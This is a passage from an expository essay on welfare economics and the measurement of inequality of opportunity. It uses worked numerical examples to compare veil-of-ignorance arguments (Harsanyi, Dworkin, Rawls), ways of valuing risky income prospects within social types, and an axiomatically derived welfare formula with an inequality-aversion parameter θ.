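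In a simpler version that economists associate with William Vickrey, the observer imagines being in other people's circumstances but keeps her own tastes. This suits the study of types quite well, because a type's prospect is only a list of incomes and probabilities, and the same φ can be used for every type. But observers with different attitudes to risk will then choose different societies. Even if they all knew exactly how well off each person would be under each outcome lottery, they could still disagree about accidents of birth, so there may be no single answer to what "someone" would choose. Wienand and colleagues instead derive a welfare formula with a similar structure from the preferences of a social planner, who judges the types' prospects without imagining becoming anyone.

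### One chance per person or one per group?

Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being each person, so she is more likely to land in a large type than a small one. *Evaluating Allocations of Opportunities* (Andreoli, Faure and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every group the same weight. In a 2022 version of the paper, Andreoli and colleagues describe an observer who believes she is equally likely to fall into any group. She calculates each group's expected utility, transforms it with a function like φ and takes a simple average across groups. If the function is concave, she prefers society B to society A. The 2022 version uses almost the same pair of societies to explain what concavity does.

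Giving the observer an equal chance of being each type, rather than each person, matters only when the groups differ in size. In the rich/poor example, it gives her a (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 65% chance of $2, though only half the population earns that much. Each of the 20 people with rich parents counts four times as much as each of the 80 with poor parents. If she had no aversion to inequality of opportunity, she would think raising two people with rich parents to $2 was as good as raising eight people with poor parents to $2, since either change raises one type's chance by 0.1.

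Her answer also depends on how we draw the groups. If we split the people with poor parents into northerners and southerners, each with a 40% chance of $2, her chance falls from 65% to about 57%. If we split them into four equal regions, it falls to 50%, even though nobody's income or prospects have changed. Wienand and colleagues rule this out with an axiom that splitting a type into two groups with identical prospects leaves welfare unchanged. They also argue that equal weights are of limited use when types differ in size, as they presumably do in nearly all real societies.

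So why give groups equal chances? In a 2021 version, Andreoli and colleagues derive the simple average from several axioms, including these:

- **Anonymity:** swapping the prospects of two groups makes a society neither better nor worse.
- **Averaging:** if one society is at least as good as another, a society made by combining their groups ranks between them.
- **Same-number independence:** adding identical groups to two societies with the same number of groups doesn't change which is better.

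Andreoli and colleagues admit that anonymity is doubtful when the groups differ in parental income, since someone might prefer that children from poor families get the better prospects. The axioms can't really justify ignoring group size, because they are applied to a society defined as a list of prospects, without population shares. An evaluator with only this list has no way to give larger groups more weight.

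They make a more direct case when they compare education in Indian states. There they treat castes, rather than the people in them, as the units that matter, and so give each caste the same weight. This is reasonable if we are asking about justice between groups. A small minority's terrible prospects shouldn't be overlooked just because few people share them, as can happen with population weights.

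Still, equal weights seem wrong for a person wondering who she will be. If 1% of people belong to a minority, she has no reason to think she has a 50% chance of joining it. Andreoli and colleagues mention another interpretation that restores population weights by treating every individual as a separate group, so that a type of 80 people counts as 80 identical groups. This fits the ex-ante view better, since that view treats each person as having a prospect. An evaluator who worries about small minorities can be more averse to inequality of opportunity instead of using equal weights. At the extreme, Van de gaer's rule depends only on the worst-off type, however small it is.

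### Dworkin's insurance market

Ronald Dworkin used a thinner veil of ignorance. In his 1981 work on equality of resources, he imagined people who know their own tastes, ambitions and attitudes to risk, but don't know whether they will have a disability or how much their talents will earn. They know how common each misfortune is, and each person assumes they are as likely as anyone else to suffer it. Everyone has the same amount of money and can spend some of it on insurance. He argued that the government should copy the insurance people would typically buy, with taxes as the premiums and benefits as the payouts.

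Dworkin thought people would insure against falling below a modest income rather than against failing to earn a fortune. The premium for insuring against failing to earn a fortune would be enormous, and anyone who turned out to be talented would have to spend their life in the best-paid job available to pay it.

Roemer argued that insurance can harm those who turn out to be unlucky. Suppose two people have $90,000 to share, and one of them has a disability and needs twice as much money as the other to be equally well off. Let the healthy person's utility be the square root of her income in thousands of dollars, and the disabled person's the square root of half his income in thousands of dollars.

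| Division | Healthy person's income | Disabled person's income | Healthy person's utility | Disabled person's utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | $45,000 | $45,000 | 6.71 | 4.74 | 5.73 |
| Best insurance | $60,000 | $30,000 | 7.75 | 3.87 | 5.81 |
| Equal utilities | $30,000 | $60,000 | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

Someone with an even chance of being the healthy or the disabled person maximises her expected utility by arranging to have *less* money if she is disabled, because a dollar does more good for a healthy person. This leaves the disabled person worse off than if the two had split the money and bought no insurance. Harsanyi's observer would make the same choice for the same reason.

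One reply is that the result depends on how strongly people dislike risk. If utility is the logarithm of effective income (all of the healthy person's income and half of the disabled person's), the best insurance gives the two people equal incomes. If utility is minus one divided by effective income, which implies a stronger dislike of risk, the disabled person receives about $52,700 and the healthy person about $37,300. But as long as people accept some trade-off between the two outcomes, the disabled person always receives less than the $60,000 he would need to be equally well off.

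The choice also depends on the kind of disadvantage. If the disabled person needs a $10,000 wheelchair and is otherwise just like the healthy person, anyone averse to risk would choose $50,000 for him and $40,000 for her, which compensates him completely. Having poor parents may be more like needing the wheelchair. It can reduce what someone earns without reducing how much they benefit from each dollar, and then insurance moves money towards people with lower earnings.

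Dworkin could also reply that he wanted to equalise resources, not welfare. If everyone had the same money and the same chance to insure, he might say, the result is fair even when someone ends up with low welfare. But the disabled person never agreed to the insurance, and it isn't clear why a choice he would have made but never did should bind him now.

Using insurance to defend the ex-ante view raises a further problem. A risk-averse person would insure against landing in the type that earns $1 in society A, and against being one of the people who earn $1 in society B. Everyone would end up with $1.50 in both societies, because she wants protection from a low income wherever the risk comes from. To distinguish the two societies, Dworkin has to allow insurance against bad circumstances but not against the results of people's own choices, so he needs a view about responsibility before the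 insurance market opens.

### Why Rawls refused to use probabilities

John Rawls's veil is thicker than Dworkin's. It hides people's tastes, plans and social position, and the odds of holding each position. Rawls thought people behind it would have no evidence for assigning probabilities, and that assuming equal probabilities out of ignorance was a poor basis for a decision that would shape their lives and their descendants' lives. His principles would secure them an acceptable minimum, and he supposed they would care little about gaining more. Other principles might leave them in an intolerable position, such as slavery. They also had to choose principles they could honestly expect to keep to, whatever position they turned out to hold.

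He concluded that they would use the maximin rule, which chooses the arrangement whose worst position is best. Mongin and Pivato point out that he thereby rejects equal probabilities, expected utility and any use of probabilities to represent ignorance. An observer could reject only some of these, for example by forming her own unequal probabilities, though different observers would then reach different conclusions. Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil have proposed a rule that combines Harsanyi's and Rawls's by averaging the sum of people's utilities and the lowest utility.

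Harsanyi thought maximin was a terrible rule for decisions under uncertainty. In 1975 he imagined a New Yorker who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so a strict follower of maximin would have to stay in New York. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, report his later warning that redistribution under maximin could be extreme enough to cause a civil war. They answer that economists often use maximin to study taxation without reaching extreme results, because very high taxes would discourage the highest earners.

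The plane example isn't quite fair to Rawls either, because travellers know that crashes are rare, while the people behind his veil have no such information. But Rawls is the one who withholds it. We know that 20% of people in the rich/poor example have rich parents, and he has to explain why someone judging that society should ignore this. His best answer is probably that he was choosing principles for the basic institutions of a society whose details the people behind the veil don't know, rather than comparing societies with known statistics. Others doubt the whole method. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that critics have asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either Harsanyi's principle or Rawls's.

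Whether maximin favours society B depends on what counts as a position. If a position is a final income, the worst one is $1 in both societies, so maximin ranks them equally. If a position is the prospect of a type, the worst one has an average of $1 in A and $1.50 in B, so maximin ranks B higher. The second reading is closer to Rawls, who, as Fleurbaey and colleagues explain, judges a person's situation by the primary goods she can expect over her lifetime. Maximin applied to the average incomes of types is Van de gaer's rule. But an expected amount requires probabilities, so an evaluator who reads Rawls this way has to use probabilities within each type while refusing to use them between types.

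## How much should inequality within a type count?

Van de gaer's rule measures each type's prospects by its average income, but two types with the same average can have very different distributions of income. Suppose everyone in one type (the steady type) earns $25,000, while in another (the spread type) half earn $10,000 and half earn $40,000. Both average $25,000, so the rule rates their prospects as equally good, though most people would probably rather belong to the steady type.

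### Four ways to value a prospect

We can value the prospect of the type with spread-out incomes by finding a guaranteed income that would be just as good. The size of that income depends on how much weight we give to the low incomes.

| Method | Steady type | Spread type | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Expected utility, square root | $25,000 | $22,500 | $2,500 |
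| Expected utility, logarithm | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Weights by rank | $25,000 | $17,500 | $7,500 |

Using the average rests on a moral claim called utilitarian reward, under which the spread of incomes within a type doesn't matter. Ramos and Van de gaer (2012) explain in *Empirical Approaches to Inequality of Opportunity* that if differences within a type come from effort, respecting them means having no aversion to them. In the spread type, perhaps the people who earn $40,000 worked harder.

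But utilitarian reward goes further than respecting what people earned. If the government took $5,000 from each low earner in the spread type and gave $5,001 to each high earner, the type's average would rise and the society would count as better. Someone who thinks hard work deserves its reward has no reason to welcome this transfer, and a supporter of liberal reward would reject it because they don't want the state to redistribute within types at all.

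Expected utility with a concave utility function gives low incomes more weight. If utility is the square root of income in thousands of dollars, incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 give utilities of about 3.16 and 6.32. Their average is 4.74, which is the square root of 22.5, so the spread type's prospect is as good as a certain $22,500. Logarithmic utility implies a stronger dislike of risk and gives $20,000.

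Ramos and Van de gaer call this moral claim "inequality-averse reward" and report two arguments for it. The first is that incomes depend partly on luck, and people generally dislike risk. The second, taken from Roemer, is that economists never have a full list of circumstances, so some inequality within a type is also unfair. These arguments could justify quite different amounts of aversion to inequality, because how much people dislike risk is unrelated to how many circumstances the economist has missed.

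Rank-dependent methods weight an income by its place in the distribution. If the weight falls steadily from the poorest member of a type to zero for the richest, the poorer half receives three quarters of the total weight, and the spread type is worth 0.75 × $10,000 + 0.25 × $40,000 = $17,500. This equals the type's average income multiplied by one minus its Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2007) value types this way in *Inequality of opportunities vs. inequality of outcomes*.

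The difference between the last two methods becomes clearer if everyone gets another $100,000. With the square root, the spread now lowers the value of the type's prospect by only about $450, because nobody is close to poor. With weights by rank, the reduction is still $7,500. Someone who worries about inequality within a type because it leaves people poor should therefore prefer the square root, while someone who minds the income gaps themselves may prefer the weights.

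Stochastic dominance doesn't require choosing a function or a set of weights. One prospect dominates another at the first order if the share of people earning at least a given amount is no lower for any amount and higher for some. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose it. For second-order dominance, we compare the average income of the poorest tenth, the poorest half and every other such fraction. Anyone who also dislikes risk would prefer a prospect that does at least as well in all these comparisons and better in some. The steady type dominates the spread type at the second order but not at the first, since a gambler might prefer the spread type for its chance of $40,000.

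This generality leaves many prospects unranked. If everyone in the steady type earned $11,000 instead, neither type would dominate the other. The spread type would have a far higher average, but its poorest half would earn $1,000 less, and an extremely cautious person might care only about that difference.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Every value in the table except the average depends on how much someone dislikes risk, so we have to decide whose risk aversion to use. Suppose we use that of each type's own members. If two types both face an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000, but members of one value income by its square root and members of the other by its logarithm, we would value their prospects at $22,500 and $20,000. We would then find inequality of opportunity between people who face the same chances, and correcting it would mean paying people for being cautious. Dworkin would presumably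 refuse, because he held people responsible for their tastes.

An evaluator who applies her own attitude to every type avoids this problem, but she may overrule people about their own lives. If the members of the spread type enjoy taking risks, it is odd to tell them that their prospect is worth less than they think. She could reply that she just thinks it bad when some people earn four times as much as others, and isn't judging risk. That view is coherent, but she can't then defend it by pointing out that people buy insurance.

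An argument from risk also requires that people faced a risk. In their 2007 paper, Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy note that if circumstances and effort fully determine incomes, nothing about a person's outcome is uncertain, and using second-order dominance would be "inappropriate and inconsistent". A woman who turned down a $40,000 job for a $10,000 one she preferred has a lower income because of her choice, not bad luck. To know how much the spread within a type should count, we need to know how much of it comes from luck.

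### Luck as a third factor

Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, therefore treat luck as a separate factor alongside circumstances and effort. They use the word only for random factors that are an acceptable source of inequality as long as they are even-handed, meaning that they affect people the same way whatever their circumstances. For example, chance plays a large part in finding a job. Equality of opportunity may not require removing its effects, but it probably requires the same odds for every ethnic group.

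The Vietnam War draft lottery illustrates brute luck. The lottery sends one of two similar men into the army, and his later life goes badly. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne would compensate people only for brute luck that strikes before they become responsible for their choices, so that everyone enters adulthood with equally valuable prospects. The draft comes later, so on his view it is enough that rich and poor men had the same chance of being called up. One reason to limit compensation in this way is that compensating people for all bad luck would require a great deal of information and heavy redistribution, which might leave everyone worse off.

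Lefranc and colleagues define strong equality of opportunity as people who make the same effort facing the same prospect, whatever their type. They also define a weak version, because few societies are likely to meet this standard. Under the weak version, no type's prospect dominates another's at the second order at any level of effort. An even weaker version rules out only cases where one type's prospect is at least as good as another's at every level of effort and better at some.

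Surveys rarely record effort, so they derive a test that uses only the income distribution of each type. They assume that effort has the same distribution in every type, as it must if we measure it by Roemer's ranks. Strong equality then implies that all types have the same income distribution. If the distributions differ, strong equality fails. But if they are the same, it may still fail, as in this example, where half of each type makes a high effort and each of the two incomes in a cell is equally likely:

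| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Type B | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |

In both types, equal numbers of people earn 1, 2, 3 and 4. In type A, people who work hard always earn more than people who don't, but in type B they can earn less. An ex-ante evaluator who looks only at each type's income distribution must judge their opportunities equal, however she values a prospect.

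The test also assumes that luck affects each member of a type independently. Lefranc and colleagues point out that many farmers' children become farmers and so suffer from the same bad weather. A drought can lower the whole type's incomes in one year, even if its members' lifetime prospects were as good as anyone's. Repeated surveys help, unless the drought permanently reduced farmers' incomes by forcing them to sell their land.

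They applied the test to French households surveyed between 1979 and 2000, with the father's occupation as the only circumstance, which gave six types and fifteen pairs to compare. In 1979, one type dominated the other in every pair but one, and always at the first order, so one need not dislike risk to agree that the children of higher-grade professionals had the best prospects and the children of farmers the worst. By 2000, the ranking had changed only a little, but the gaps had narrowed. The average disposable income of the best-off type was 1.89 times that of the worst-off type in 1979 and 1.46 times in 2000.

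In France, incomes were about equally spread, relative to the average, in all six types, so the choice between the average and a more cautious method made little difference. In 1994, however, the children of artisans had a 5% higher average disposable income than the children of lower-grade professionals but also faced more risk, so neither type dominated the other.

Kobus, Kapera and Peragine (2020), in *Measuring multidimensional inequality of opportunity*, found that within-type inequality mattered much more in the United States. They studied earnings, education and body mass index together, and aversion to inequality within types accounted for more than half of the inequality of opportunity they measured. But their index compares a society with one in which everyone has the average outcome, so they would find some inequality of opportunity even if all types had identical prospects, as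 long as outcomes varied within types. An evaluator may well object to that variation, but it isn't inequality *between* prospects. The French comparison avoids this problem because it uses the spread within types only to decide which type is better off.

### Reforms that narrow the gap on every view of risk

Stochastic dominance can show that one type has better prospects than another, but not whether a reform has brought them closer together. In *Robust inequality of opportunity comparisons*, Andreoli, Havnes and Lefranc (2018) propose a test for this that doesn't require choosing an attitude to risk. It compares how much a person with given preferences would value each type's prospects. A reform equalises opportunity if the difference between the two values doesn't grow under any preferences. They concentrate on preferences that weight incomes by rank, and allow the weights to take almost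 any form.

Applying the criterion means comparing people at the same percentile of each type, such as the median earners, and calculating the gap between their incomes. A reform can satisfy the criterion only if this gap doesn't grow at any percentile. This condition is also sufficient if one type is ahead at every percentile both before and after the reform, but not if each type is ahead at some percentiles.

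The steady and spread types show why. Suppose a reform raises the low earners in the spread type from $10,000 to $20,000. The gap between the types' poorer halves falls from $15,000 to $5,000, while the gap between their richer halves stays at $15,000. Someone who gives three quarters of the weight to the poorer half now values both types at $25,000 and thinks the reform has removed all inequality of opportunity. Someone who compares averages thought the types were equal before the reform and now sees the spread type ahead by $5,000. They judge the reform differently because they disagree about which type was better off before it.

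When people disagree like this, Andreoli, Havnes and Lefranc consider only increasingly cautious preferences until everyone who remains agrees on which type is ahead, which they prove is always possible. But the more preferences they have to exclude, the less meaningful the agreement is. They suggest ruling out levelling down by also requiring that average welfare, or the welfare of the worst-off type, does not fall.

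They used the method to study a large expansion of child care in Norway. After a 1975 law, the share of children aged three to six in subsidised child care rose from less than 10% to over 28% within four years. Some municipalities expanded much faster than others, so the researchers could compare children young enough to benefit with slightly older children in both the faster and the slower municipalities. The outcome was earnings between the ages of 30 and 36, and the circumstance was the parents' earnings.

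They first compared children whose parents were in the second, fifth and ninth tenths of the earnings distribution. Children of richer parents were ahead at virtually every percentile with or without the expansion, but the expansion narrowed the gaps at almost all of them. People with very different attitudes to risk should therefore agree that opportunities became more equal.

This is about as strong as evidence of equalisation gets, but we can learn little about poverty from it. Among children of low-earning parents, the gains were small at the bottom of the earnings distribution and larger towards the top. Part of the narrowing between the groups came from losses among the highest earners with rich parents. The lowest-earning adults gained little, and a society could keep equalising opportunity for a long time without helping them much.

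### Equal chances of destitution

Suppose a society has fully equalised opportunities, but in every type one person in twenty becomes destitute because of an unpredictable illness. An index that measures only the gap between types would show no inequality. An evaluator who also cares about how good prospects are can value them less because of the risk of destitution, and a concave function lowers her valuation further. If she uses averages, though, she will prefer this society to one with a safety net that lowers average income by a dollar.

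Kanbur and Wagstaff (2014), in *How Useful is Inequality of Opportunity as a Policy Construct?*, argue that what we owe people depends on more than whether their chances were equal, even when they chose to take a risk. They begin with Milton Friedman's 1962 example of people with equal endowments who voluntarily enter a lottery with very unequal prizes. Friedman claims that redistributing the prizes afterwards would deny them the opportunity to enter it. He thought that much real-life inequality arises this way, for instance when a young woman tries to become a film star instead of joining the civil service.

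Kanbur and Wagstaff ask what we should do if one of the prizes is destitution. They imagine someone serving soup to people who have nothing, and asking each of them whether bad circumstances or lack of effort brought them there before filling the bowl. They find this "morally repugnant" and conclude that, at least for extreme outcomes, concern for how people end up overrides any concern for opportunity. They add that the losers may have children, who did not enter the lottery but grow up poor because their parents lost it. Equality of opportunity then requires helping the children, while Friedman's argument rules out redistribution among the parents.

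The soup line is a persuasive case for a minimum that nobody should fall below. The case is stronger when brute luck caused the destitution, since the victims didn't choose to gamble. But it doesn't show that inequality within a type matters above that minimum. We could feed everyone without asking questions and still think it fair that a successful actress earns ten times as much as an unsuccessful one. We could also believe that interrogating hungry people is wrong because it humiliates them, without believing that their poverty is unjust.

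### Deciding as if you knew who would lose

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) makes an objection that doesn't depend on extreme poverty. Suppose Ann and Bob face two possible arrangements. In one, each has a utility of 2 for certain. In the other, a coin toss gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Each has an expected utility of 2 either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one arrangement. But an evaluator knows that the toss will leave someone with 0. She doesn't know who, but if she is impartial, that shouldn't matter to her. Fleurbaey argues that relying on Ann's and Bob's indifference respects only their ignorance, because one of them would object once they learned the result of the toss.

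His larger example is climate change. Suppose it will either benefit people at high latitudes and harm people at low ones, or do the reverse. In either case, the resulting distribution will be much worse than the present one. If everyone has a chance of gaining, nobody's expected utility has to fall. An evaluator who considers only expected utilities would then call climate change harmless, even though she is certain she will regret it.

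This objection applies directly to types, because the ex-ante view gets its probabilities by counting outcomes. If a type has 1,000 members and its prospect includes a 5% chance of destitution, 50 of them will be destitute, even if we call this a risk that all 1,000 share.

Fleurbaey instead finds, for each possible outcome, the equal level of utility that would be as good as the actual distribution, and then averages these levels, weighted by their probabilities. If we find the equal level with square roots, as we did for incomes, Ann and Bob's coin toss is worth (½ × √4 + ½ × √0)² = 1 whichever way it lands, which is worse than the certain 2. But if both get 4 on heads and both get 0 on tails, the equal levels are 4 and 0, and the average is 2. Fleurbaey's evaluator accepts this risk because it creates no inequality.

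However, the method can make the value of one person's gamble depend on someone the gamble doesn't affect. If Ann tosses a coin for 4 or 0 while Bob keeps 2 for certain, the value falls from 2 to about 1.71, even though Ann doesn't mind the risk and Bob loses nothing. Fleurbaey acknowledges that this is a serious difficulty. The dead are the only people who face no risk, and it would be strange if their welfare affected which risks we should take.

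Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) defend the underlying idea with a medical example in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger named Teresa gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one child with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), with equal odds for each child. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian concerned only with Adam would choose it, as would one concerned only with Bill.

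Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that Teresa should choose the first medicine. They assume that she cares about equality and that, if she knew which child would lose, she would rightly prefer 0.8 for both, whichever child it was. It seems irrational to choose the second medicine when she knows that she would choose the first with full information. The argument wouldn't apply if only Adam needed treatment, because she would then choose the second medicine if she knew he would gain from it and the first if she knew he would lose.

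The argument is convincing to anyone who shares Teresa's concern for how people end up. A committed defender of the ex-ante view doesn't share it, and might say that he would still choose the second medicine even if he knew Bill would lose, as long as the loser had been chosen fairly. His choice would then be the same one he would make with full information, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would need a different argument against him.

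### Does a fair chance count for anything?

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take this reply seriously and distinguish two reasons for valuing equal chances. One is that a lottery prevents favouritism. If that is the only reason, the chance itself has no value once we know that Teresa is impartial, and she should choose the first medicine. The other is that a chance may be a good that people can share when they can't share the thing itself, which would explain Diamond's preference for a coin toss.

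If the chance is a good in itself, Teresa must include it in her description of what happens. The unlucky child then ends up with a utility of 0.65 but has had an even chance of perfect sight. Teresa may reasonably decide that this is better than both children having 0.8 with no chance of more. She would make the same choice with full information, because the loser would still have had a chance. The principle of deciding with full information is therefore compatible with valuing fair chances, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't say which view of fairness is right.

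A fair chance seems to matter, but as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out, it doesn't improve the life of someone who loses. It might give Bill less reason to complain of unfair treatment, but it won't help him read. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that a person's final well-being and her expected well-being both count, at least for choices that affect who will exist.

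If both count, an evaluator can't rely on the prospects of types alone. *Measuring Unfair Inequality* (Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl 2022) combines equality of opportunity with freedom from poverty. It works out what people's incomes would be if every type had the same average and nobody fell below the poverty line, then measures how far actual incomes are from these. If the poverty line were $15,000, the low earners in the spread type would add to unfair inequality even though their type's average is as high as the steady type's. By this measure, unfair inequality in the United States has grown since 1980.

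This approach takes account of the hardship of people in the soup line without treating all inequality within a type as unfair. Its weakness is that it makes a large moral difference whether someone's income is just below the poverty line or just above it, whereas a concave utility function lets the concern fade gradually as incomes rise. But a poverty line is easier to explain and defend in public than the curvature of a utility function.

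Many people seem to hold mixed views of this kind. In an experiment reported in *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013), participants chose between a safe payment and a gamble. The researchers then paired them, and participants divided a pair's total earnings, either as one of the pair or as an impartial spectator. Many cared only that everyone had had the same opportunities, and left the earnings as they were. But most favoured some redistribution, and many treated luck and choice differently. They would share the winnings between a lucky and an unlucky gambler, but not between a gambler and someone who had played safe.

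Ramos and Van de gaer describe a similar result from an experiment in which participants worked before dividing the money. A large majority held people responsible for how long they had chosen to work, but not for the price the experimenters had randomly assigned to their work.

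## How can unequal prospects be combined into one measure of welfare?

After valuing each type's prospect, we still have to combine these values into a judgement of the whole society. Van de gaer's rule uses the average income of the worst-off type, which is $1.40 in the rich/poor example. The rule is easy to calculate and doesn't require us to decide how much inequality of opportunity matters. But a gain to any other type doesn't change the result, so the society's value would still be $1.40 if everyone with rich parents earned $200.

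Terschuur (2025), in *Locally Robust Policy Learning*, describes two milder rules that also start from the types' average incomes. One multiplies the average income of the whole society by one minus the Gini coefficient of the types' averages, which gives $1.42 in the example. The other applies a concave function to each type's average before combining them, which gives $1.49 if the function is the logarithm. Both rules depend only on average income when circumstances have no effect on income, and penalise all inequality when circumstances fully determine income.

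It is hard to choose between such formulas just by looking at them, so economists often start from axioms, which are simple conditions a reasonable ranking should satisfy. They then work out which formulas satisfy these axioms.

### From axioms to a formula

Wienand and colleagues imagine a social planner who ranks societies by the prospects of their types. They begin with types of equal size and five axioms, given here with descriptive names.

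| Axiom | Meaning | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Pareto | A society is better if every type's prospect is at least as good and some type's is better | Measures of the gap alone, and Van de gaer's rule, which ignores gains to better-off types |
| Independence of unaffected types | A type with the same prospect in two societies doesn't affect which is better | Terschuur's Gini rule |
| Anonymity | Swapping the prospects of two types makes no difference | Preferring that the better prospects go to children of poor parents |
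| Aversion to inequality of opportunity | Giving two types the average of their prospects never makes a society worse | Preferring that people know their fates at birth |
| Independence for equal societies | If everyone facing one prospect is better than everyone facing another, it remains better after mixing both with the same third prospect | Weighting incomes by rank within a type |

Under the Gini rule, whether a reform is good can depend on the incomes of types it doesn't affect. Suppose there are three equally large types, and two of them have average incomes of $10,000 and $20,000. A reform gives $1,000 to each person in the poorer of these two types and costs each person in the richer one $2,000. The third type is unaffected, but the reform is good under the rule if that type averages $5,000 and bad if it averages $30,000. Someone who cares about how types rank might accept this,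 but she may then have to find out the incomes of unaffected people before she can judge a reform.

The aversion axiom is quite weak. If one type has an 80% chance of $2 and the other a 60% chance, the axiom requires that giving both a 70% chance be at least as good. The planner may be indifferent between the two situations, so the axiom doesn't exclude utilitarianism.

Each axiom contributes something to the formula. If unaffected types never matter, the planner can give each type a score and add up the scores. Anonymity means that she uses the same scoring rule for every type. When opportunities are equal, choosing between societies is the same as choosing between lotteries, so independence for equal societies leads to expected utility. A type's score is therefore φ(U), where U is the expected utility of its prospect. Strict Pareto makes φ an increasing function, and aversion to inequality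 of opportunity makes it concave. (The proof requires at least three types, or an extra technical axiom if there are only two.)

The utilities here come from the planner's own choices. She ranks one prospect above another if she would rather everyone faced the first, regardless of how the members of a type feel about risk.

Many functions φ are still possible. To narrow them down, Wienand and colleagues strengthen the last axiom. Suppose that, in two societies, everyone has an even chance of facing either their own type's prospect or getting $1 for sure. The stronger axiom requires that replacing the $1 with $2 doesn't change which society is better. The replacement adds the same amount to every type's expected utility, so the ranking can't depend on the general level of utility. The only functions φ with this property are straight lines and exponential functions of the form −exp(−θU), where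 θ is positive.

Three more axioms extend the result to types of different sizes. The planner must rank societies with equally large types as before, and neither copying the whole population nor splitting a type into identical groups may change a society's value. In the rich/poor example, we can split the people with poor parents into four groups with 20% of the population each, so that all five groups are the same size. Four of them have the same score, so the poor type gets a weight of 0.8.

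The final formula is

V = −(1/θ) ln Σ q(s) exp(−θU(s)),

where q(s) is the population share of type s, U(s) is its expected utility, and Σ means adding over all types. When θ is zero, V is just the average of the types' expected utilities.

### What θ does in the rich/poor example

With logarithmic utility, $1 has a utility of 0 and $2 has a utility of about 0.693. The rich type's expected utility is 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624 and the poor type's is 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277. For several values of θ, the table shows V and the poor type's weight, along with the certain income that would be just as good if everyone had it.

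| θ | V | Matching certain income | Poor type's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | $1.41 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.330 | $1.39 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.299 | $1.35 | 0.99 |
| Grows without limit | 0.277 | $1.32 | 1 |

Even when θ is zero, the society is valued at less than its average income of $1.50, because logarithmic utility penalises all variation in income. At θ = 2, the planner would give up about a further 1.6% of everyone's income to equalise the types' expected utilities at their present average.

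θ is easier to understand through the types' weights. A type's weight is the rate at which V rises with that type's expected utility. At θ = 2, the poor type (80 people) has a weight of 0.89 and the rich type (20 people) has a weight of 0.11. A small gain in expected utility therefore counts twice as much for a person with poor parents as for one with rich parents.

The formula ranges from utilitarian to maximin. If utility equals income, the maximin case is Van de gaer's rule. With logarithmic utility, the maximin case still depends only on the worst-off type, but gives $1.32 rather than $1.40 because it accounts for the spread of incomes within that type.

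The reform from the first section raised the rich type's chance of $2 from 0.9 to 1 and lowered the poor type's from 0.4 to 0.39. With logarithmic utility, a planner would accept this reform if θ is below about 2.4 and reject it if θ is higher, but the axioms don't determine which planner is right.

Sometimes we can compare two societies without choosing a value of θ. Wienand and colleagues prove that if one society is at least as good as another for every θ, it is also at least as good for a much larger class of functions φ, including logarithms and many powers. The equalised society, where both types have an even chance of $2, is exactly as good as the original at θ = 0 and better at every higher value, so it is at least as good for all of these functions.

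### Three ways to calculate the same value

Wienand and colleagues show that the formula has other forms that are easier to interpret. In one, an imaginary critic chooses how much weight each type gets, trying to make the society look as bad as possible. The critic would like to put all the weight on the worst-off type, but faces a penalty for departing from the true population shares. The penalty is 1/θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. If p(s) is the weight the critic gives to type s and q(s) is that type's population share, the divergence is Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)].

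At θ = 2, the critic's best choice is to give the poor type a weight of 0.89. The weighted average of the types' utilities is then 0.316 and the penalty is 0.014, so V = 0.330. A higher θ lowers the penalty for departing from the population shares, so the critic moves more weight to the worst-off type.

Another form subtracts a penalty for unequal opportunity from average utility. At θ = 2, the result is 0.347 − 0.017 = 0.330. If every type's expected utility rises by the same amount, the average rises and the penalty doesn't change. This form is useful for comparing real societies, because it separates differences in general prosperity from differences in opportunity.

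When θ or the gaps between types are small, the penalty is roughly θ/2 times the variance of the types' expected utilities. This approximation is reasonable at θ = 2, where it gives a penalty of 0.019 instead of the exact 0.017. But at θ = 10 it gives a V of 0.250, which is below even the poor type's expected utility. No sensible average of the two types could be that low, so the exact formula is better when aversion to inequality of opportunity is strong.

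### The resemblance to unknown probabilities

Many people would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails, even if they think the two equally likely. Decision theorists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. Society B from an earlier section is like the fair coin, because everyone has an even chance of $2. Society A is like the coin with two identical sides, because one type is certain of $2 and the other is certain of $1.

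The mathematics is the same if we replace possible states of the world with types. Wienand and colleagues point out that their formula matches one Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001 for people who worry that their model of the world is wrong. In Hansen and Sargent's setting, the critic's penalty measures how far a feared model departs from the preferred one.

However, the reasons for caution about the strange coin don't apply to the planner. Someone who faces the coin doesn't know the probabilities, whereas the planner knows every type's prospect and population share, so caution about ignorance can't justify her choice of θ. Equally, people who think ambiguity aversion is irrational have no reason to object to θ on those grounds. She chooses θ because she thinks it unfair that some types have worse prospects than others, and she needs a moral argument for that view.

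### Does it matter whose children are disadvantaged?

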